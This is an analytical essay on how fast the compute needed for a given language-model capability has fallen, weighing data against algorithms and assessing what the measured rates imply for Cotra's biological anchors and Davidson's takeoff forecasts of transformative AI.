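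Patel and Han ran a version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. They combined the recipes and collections, trained models from scratch with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare losses because the training text varied.

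At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, a halving time of about 20 months. Six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, a halving time of about 38 months. Improving both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total, a halving time of roughly 18 months. The combined gain is again much smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, but they are referring to benchmark scores, and independent effects on scores needn't produce compute savings that multiply.

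This is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models after 2019. Larger models could be different. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large one may learn more from a huge, messy collection than from repeated passes over a small, clean one. Newer recipes may help more by keeping big training runs stable, which a small experiment can't show. Tuning was limited, and the uncertainty in the result for recipes is probably larger than the published error bars.

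The experiment also leaves out much of what Millidge described. Most of Patel and Han's text collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so they show the value of better filtering. They contain none of the private expert-written data that leading developers buy, and the study didn't test synthetic data.

Better data is a more natural explanation for the faster estimates based on benchmarks than for the eight-month estimate by Ho and colleagues. They scored models by how well they predict fixed collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Training on worked mathematics problems should do little for that score but may greatly improve benchmark results. Fogelson, a co-author of Gundlach's study, similarly told a reader that the team measured loss and didn't claim that data accounts for the rest of the 22,000-fold gain.

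### Savings that leave out the teacher

Distillation can make data look especially efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate an earlier one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of BERT's training compute, so comparing the two would show a gain of about 33x. But DistilBERT required BERT to be trained first, and the two training runs together took about 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation saves nothing for whoever first wants a model that capable. The same problem arises when developers use a large model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one.

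Distillation doesn't explain all of the progress. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find fast progress, and Ho wasn't convinced that distillation's effect was large enough to account for it. Ho also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement, but better data can, and better post-training methods could also have contributed.

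### Byrnes's accounting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He accepts that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction were important, but thinks other improvements to the core learning method improved training efficiency by less than 10x between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. His rough estimates are 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for methods they didn't test.

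Byrnes puts better data, longer context and fuller use of each chip in separate categories. He also separates changes such as reasoning training, which he thinks efficiency figures describe poorly. One reader objected that reasoning training lets a smaller model match a larger one on many tasks, so it reduces the compute needed for a given score just as a better architecture does. The objection is reasonable, and it means that Byrnes's 10x estimate covers only one kind of progress and shouldn't replace the broader rates.

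Byrnes also tried to explain a much higher figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of around 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. He cited the 1.68x a year that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers and guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year".

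A gain of 4x a year would compound to more than 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes thought that even a more cautious reading of Amodei's claim implied at least 3,000x, far more than he could find in the history of Transformers. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average since 2018. Amodei's wording supports their reading, since he said progress had probably sped up.

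Byrnes suspects that part of the 4x is double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and communication between them reduces this to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5x improvement, but an outsider would see only that it had more compute and was using it as fully as before. One reader collected published figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that utilization stayed between 30% and 55%, which fits Byrnes's view that engineers work hard to keep utilization from falling.

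A simpler explanation is that Amodei was counting hardware as well. He wrote that more efficient use of hardware and new chips both shift the curve, and noted that the older 1.68x figure included neither. If the price of an operation falls by 1.3x a year, the rate Byrnes takes from Epoch AI, then 4x a year leaves about 3.1x for everything else, which is close to the eight-month estimate.

As a check on his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. That is a 600-fold fall in cost, which would be a halving time of about nine months if it all came from algorithms. Byrnes suggested this breakdown:

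| Cause | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Fuller use of the chips | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

Only algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40x, which is a halving time of about 16 months. With algorithms alone, the halving time is about three years. Byrnes chose these factors to see whether his account was plausible, so they aren't measurements. But Patel and Han later measured 3.7x for recipes and 12.0x for data over a similar period, which is fairly close to his guesses.

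The replies also show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether algorithms or data produced a gain. One reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark, and saw this as evidence for large algorithmic gains. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books as the other models. Nobody can say which explanation is right without retraining the models on each other's data.

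The same reader listed 15 methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, all used in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3. A member of Gundlach's team replied that such methods fall outside the period they were trying to explain. Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience of training language models, and he raised his estimate after readers objected to an earlier version. His figure of 10x is a useful challenge to much faster rates, but it could easily be too low because of developers' private methods.

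### What happens if compute stops growing

Every halving time for language models comes from a period when developers were rapidly increasing training compute. If some of the measured gains depend on that growth, those gains would slow when compute growth slows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with the first version of Gundlach's results. With the actual growth in compute from 2017 to 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rises only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

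Even the slower rate depends mainly on the replacement of LSTMs with Transformers, which accounts for most of the 155x. The other changes in Gundlach's revised reconstruction gave just 2.6x between 2017 and 2023, a halving time of more than four years. That figure leaves out better data. Patel and Han compared recipes and data at the same compute, so their combined halving time of 18 months is closer to what a forecaster would need if training budgets were fixed, at least for small models.

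The effect on policy could be large. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. In the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability is assumed to fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would fit under the cap after about four years. If much of the threefold rate depends on larger training runs, it would take longer for such a model to fit under the cap.

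Progress at fixed compute could also be faster than these figures suggest. A company that stopped expanding at 10^27 FLOP could still look for methods that help little at 10^18 FLOP, and there may be more of them to find. Reasoning training is probably one such method, since a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for solving them. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could raise or lower an estimate for a fixed-compute world.

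The choice of reference matters for the biological anchors forecast even while compute keeps growing. Cotra stated the training requirements in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer. The Transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs will grow as training runs get larger, but this doesn't reduce the compute that a 2020 Transformer would need. Only improvements over 2020 methods can reduce it, including any whose savings grow with scale.

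## The anchors forecast with measured rates put in

A simplified calculation shows how strongly Cotra's forecast depends on the growth rate. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and a requirement near the middle of Cotra's range is about 10^35, so the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, with no ceiling on algorithmic progress or limit on spending, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

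Scott Alexander compared the expected and measured growth rates in a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post looking back at the forecast. By his figures, Cotra expected growth of 3.6x a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms, and Epoch AI has since measured 10.7x a year, including a factor of 3.0 from algorithms.

| Growth assumed | Yearly factor | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
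|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| Old forecast with only the algorithmic factor replaced | 8.3x | 13 | 2033 |
| Measured growth | 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |

Replacing the algorithmic factor alone removes more than eight of the ten years. But the calculation is too crude to give a real date. Twelve years at the measured rate would require physical compute to grow about five million-fold, and budgets can't grow fast enough to support that for long. The calculation also puts the old forecast at 2042, ten years before Cotra's actual median.

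### What the ceilings do

Cotra capped the total efficiency gain over the century at between 100x and 100,000x, depending on the anchor. With a halving time of eight months, algorithms would reach 100x in about 4.4 years (6.6 halvings), 1,000x in 6.6 years, 10,000x in 8.9 years and 100,000x in 11.1 years. At Cotra's own rates, the same gains would take 20 to 33 years.

The table shows how much this matters by giving the year in which a developer could meet the median requirement for two of the anchors. The calculation starts from Cotra's figures for 2025, in which $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. After that, the compute a developer can afford grows 1.87x a year as budgets rise and prices fall. The calculation assumes that algorithmic progress starts in 2025 and stops at the ceiling, and it ignores Cotra's limit on spending, which would take effect in the early 2040s.

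| Algorithmic progress | Short horizon (10^31 FLOP) | Medium horizon (3 × 10^34 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's halving time | 2037 | 2044 |
| Eight months, with Cotra's ceiling | 2034 | 2043 |
| Eight months, no ceiling | 2031 | 2036 |

For the medium horizon, the measured rate makes almost no difference if the ceiling stays in place. Cotra's slower rate already produces a gain of about 650x by 2044. The ceiling is 1,000x, so faster progress can add only another factor of 1.5, which cheaper chips and bigger budgets would provide in less than a year. Removing the ceiling brings the date forward by seven years.

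Anyone who enters a shorter halving time in Cotra's spreadsheet also has to decide whether the ceilings still make sense. If the compute needed for a fixed performance has halved every eight months since 2020, the total gain passed 100x in mid-2024, and a ceiling of 100x for the whole century is too low. The evidence from small models challenges the ceilings less, because Patel and Han found a gain of only about 15x in six years when they tested recipes and data together at fixed compute.

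Cotra applied her rates from 2025, but the measured rates also cover earlier years. Adding five years of earlier progress at eight months per halving, again with no ceiling, moves the medium-horizon date from 2036 to about 2033.

### Was the algorithmic rate the main error?

Alexander thinks that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, "got killed" on that parameter. He credits Cotra with coming close on both the growth of spending and the falling price of compute. She had no separate term for longer training runs, which he considers a reasonable simplification.

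| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is the old total divided by the old algorithmic factor. In the table, 3.6 is both the measured growth of physical compute and the old forecasts' growth of effective compute. Alexander describes effective compute growing 10.7x a year as AI getting 10.7x "better" each year. That is loose, because a model with ten times the effective compute doesn't do ten times as well on any particular task.

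Other accounts give the old total as 2.5x a year, which comes from the settings of Davidson's interactive model. In those settings, the world economy grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing by 19%, and the share of computing used for training by 55%. Together these make physical compute grow 1.9x a year. Better algorithms multiply this by a little over 1.2x, and slowly improving hardware accounts for the rest.

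Cotra's long-run rates also come to about 2.5x a year. From 2025, she assumes that spending grows 1.41x a year, compute per dollar 1.32x, and algorithmic efficiency between 1.22x and 1.41x depending on the anchor, which multiply to between 2.3x and 2.6x. She expected much faster growth before 2025, as developers raised their spending to what they could already afford. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 4 × 10^26 in five years requires growth of about 5x a year. Alexander's 3.6x may be an average that includes those years.

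The choice affects how much blame falls on algorithms. These are the years needed to close the same gap of twelve orders of magnitude:

| Old total | Nothing corrected | Only algorithms corrected | Only physical compute corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 22 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| 2.5x | 30 | 16 | 18 | 12 |

With the lower figure of 2.5x, the old forecast gives 2050, close to Cotra's published median. But correcting physical compute alone then moves the forecast 12 years earlier, nearly as much as the 14 years from correcting algorithms. The results support Alexander's diagnosis much more clearly with 3.6x than with 2.5x.

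Cotra's compute forecast has held up fairly well so far. In a reply to readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said that she had predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. Her long-run total is lower because she forecast slow growth in physical compute after 2025. That growth forecast may turn out to be too low, but measurements from 2020 to 2025 can't show whether it is. In those years, however, algorithmic progress was already faster than she had assumed.

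### The Takeoff Speeds update

Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model extends Cotra's with a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The interactive version, at its central settings, gives full automation of the economy around 2040.

In 2025 John Crox updated those settings and got a date of about 2030. Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates and also changed the estimate of how much compute full automation would take. The growth rates therefore account for only part of the result, although Alexander attributes it to them.

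| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox used growth rates of 4x to 5x a year for physical compute and 3x for algorithmic efficiency, or about 12x in total. Davidson's model does not let users set efficiency growth directly. In the model, algorithms improve because developers put more researchers and computing into research, and each doubling of those inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To reproduce the measured 3x, Crox set the inputs to grow 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The model therefore sustains the measured rate only while these inputs keep growing that fast.

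The new requirement is based on a judgement that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox estimated that those systems had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, relative to 2022 algorithms. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Applying that assumption from 2.5% upward gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, compared with 10^36 in the original model.

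That reduction of almost four orders of magnitude depends on a number that Crox admitted was hard to support with data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

Changing the growth rates first brings the forecast forward by more than five years, but changing them after lowering the requirement brings it forward by only about three. Part of this change comes from faster growth in physical compute, so algorithms account for well under half of the update's total shift. The update supports Alexander's claim that the old rate was too slow, but not the claim that correcting the growth rates is enough to reach 2030.

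Crox didn't expect the measured growth to last, either. Keeping physical compute on trend after about 2030 would require single companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training. He therefore assumed that compute growth would slow from 2025 onwards and that algorithmic progress would slow half as much. His final scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

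### Fixed values and uncertain ones

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the forecast in 2022 for a different reason. As Alexander quotes him, he thought the model was overconfident because it treated compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values" instead of distributions that could change over time. He had two more years of data than Cotra, and he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

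In the medium-horizon calculation from 2025, without a ceiling, a halving time of 30 months gives 2045, 24 months gives 2044, 16 months gives 2041 and eight months gives 2036. A forecaster who thought all four possible would spread some probability over the whole decade. Cotra's model used one halving time for each anchor, so it left out this uncertainty. The model did include a great deal of uncertainty about how much compute a transformative model needs.

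This probably made the forecast give too little probability to early dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the report, Alexander gave its headline results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2026, he thought the typical forecaster's median had moved into the period to which the report had given less than 10%. He suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, with a distribution for each input, might have identified the algorithmic rate as the number to research. Cotra did publish tools that let readers try their own values. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked at the time that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

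### Doubts about the anchors themselves

The forecast date depends on the starting requirement as well as the rate of improvement, and some critics think the starting requirement was the real problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlights an argument by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip.

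Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. This fits poorly with a model in which the requirement falls every year. Over 20 years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 50 to 1,000 with Cotra's halving times of two to three and a half years, and by a factor of a billion with a halving time of eight months. If the estimate isn't tied to 2020, we can't know which year to start counting the halvings from. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

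The choice of anchor matters more than he claimed. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which takes almost 13 years to cross at 3.6x a year and nearly seven at 10.7x. He had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He also thought the differences between horizons were small compared with the effects of exponential growth. The average of the anchors did come out in a reasonable place.

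A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong also objected to the cancelling. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the reply argued that worms have no bearing on how much compute it takes to build an intelligent machine. Averaging such an estimate with others from the same method hides the fault and gives no reason to trust the rest.

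The same reply compared the forecast to a back-of-the-envelope estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. This works well when each guess is off by a factor of about two, because five independent errors of that size typically put the product off by a factor of about five. It fails when the forecaster doesn't know what determines one of the quantities, because the error in that guess has no natural limit. The author thought the compute requirement was such a quantity, and that estimating it was the hard part of the forecast.

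That is a serious objection to using the anchors as evidence, but it matters less for the forecast date when effective compute grows quickly. An error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement shifts the date by about seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5x a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7x. The forecast therefore depends less on biology with the measured rates than with Cotra's.

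### New ways of using compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the method, had predicted that it would fail because researchers would find ways of using compute that the model didn't describe. Alexander concluded in his retrospective that no such shift had happened. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, and letting models compute for longer before they answer, were the sort of change he had meant. He said a change within deep learning could still invalidate the calculation if it saved more than halving the cost every two years would.

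The person who replied on LessWrong agreed and credited much of the recent speed-up to this extra computation, done when a model is used. Another reader defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person and adds little compared with the many orders of magnitude that larger training runs have supplied.

This is partly a dispute about which gains to count as efficiency. Better post-training raises benchmark scores, so benchmark-based estimates already count some of it. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because Cotra's model used a single smooth rate for such gains and set it far too low. But his point leads to nearly the same correction as Alexander's diagnosis, which is to assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls faster.

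### Would a better number have changed the forecast?

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that any single input was to blame. The reader suggested that social pressure may have settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning and did not accuse her of deception.

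Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into the report. He said Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, and her other inputs were more or less right, so she had little room to influence the result. Even if she had adjusted the measured rate up instead of down, he said, the forecast would still have been far too late.

That last claim is only partly right. In the calculation with twelve orders of magnitude, replacing 1.3x a year with the unadjusted halving time of 16 months closes the gap in 18 years instead of 22, which is 2038. A halving time of 12 months closes it in 16 years, which is 2036. Both dates are later than most forecasters now expect, but to a reader in 2020, a forecast of 2036 would have looked very different from one of 2052.

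The first reader also disputed that Cotra had little room to reach earlier dates. Her 2022 update shortened the forecast through several changes to the model, none of which simply raised the algorithmic rate, so reasonable versions of the model could evidently give earlier dates. One forecaster wrote in the same discussion that putting his own preferred values into the model had moved his expectations from about 2050 to about 2030.

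The exchange shows that the model could produce dates decades apart, depending on values that the evidence available in 2020 could not settle. One of those values was the rate of efficiency improvement, which Cotra set slower than the measured rate. The exchange does not show that social pressure affected her choices, and that suspicion is nearly impossible to test.

### Cotra's reasons for a slower rate

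Cotra expected slower progress on a transformative task than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet was a narrow benchmark that researchers could work on directly. Later measurements don't show slower progress on broader tasks. Predicting text draws on far more knowledge than sorting photographs, yet its estimated halving time is about eight months. Estimates based on wide collections of benchmarks, or on the length of software tasks that a model can complete, give even shorter halving times. The error bars are wide, but the central values all count against adjusting for slower progress.

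Cotra was right that some progress on a benchmark doesn't carry over to other work, but other gains have more than made up for this. Ho lowered his best guess for the yearly efficiency gain because developers tune models to popular tests, and still arrived at 10x.

Her other reason was that a transformative task might consist of several partly independent problems. The evidence on text and images counts against this, because one basic design, the Transformer, now handles both.

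In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, even as their software skills improved very quickly. If a transformative model needs those abilities and the compute required for them falls slowly, the compute required for the whole model will fall slowly too. Nobody has measured a halving time for research judgement.

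How wrong Cotra was also depends on what counts as an algorithm. She defined incremental progress as better architectures and learning algorithms. For training recipes alone, Patel and Han measured a halving time of about 38 months in small models, and Byrnes's estimate for the core learning method, 30% a year, is almost the same as her 1.3x. Her rate may have been about right for the kind of progress she defined. But her forecast was still too slow because it had no separate term for better data, which also reduces the compute a model needs.

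The later evidence covers tasks much closer to Cotra's target than ImageNet was, which is a good reason to drop her adjustment. But it doesn't measure how quickly the compute needed to train a transformative model falls. That would require knowing the amount at two dates, and researchers don't yet know it at one, because no model has had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

### How Cotra revised her forecast

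Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

A faster measured halving time was not among her main reasons. The most important was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. She had also come to think that such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short-horizon training, which uses less compute, more plausible.

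She also corrected a starting value, because compute in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. At the slow rates of algorithmic progress she used, a tenfold difference equals about seven to twelve years of progress.

Cotra did change her view of algorithmic progress in one respect. In the report, she had extended past trends in hardware and software without considering what drove them. She now expected both trends to speed up, because profitable AI products would attract more investment in research and early AI systems would do some of the research themselves. Davidson later modeled this mechanism. Cotra attributed most of the revision to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world.

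Her expected dates have moved closer since then. In an early 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely. The report's target is a large effect on the economy, which could take longer, particularly where it depends on factories and robots. She thought that AI systems might be running their own chip production within a year or two of outperforming experts at remote tasks.

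In January 2026, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she also published forecasts for the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI systems would do nearly all AI research and development by then. Her test was whether the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the top human expert in every domain.

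Within weeks, Cotra thought part of this forecast was too cautious. She had expected the longest time horizon that METR measured to reach 24 hours by December. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Still, the model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

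These software forecasts extrapolate what models can do, so she doesn't have to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs. In the February post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule out the automation of AI research in the near future. She kept her estimate for 2026 at about 10% and thought automation was much more likely in the following three to five years.
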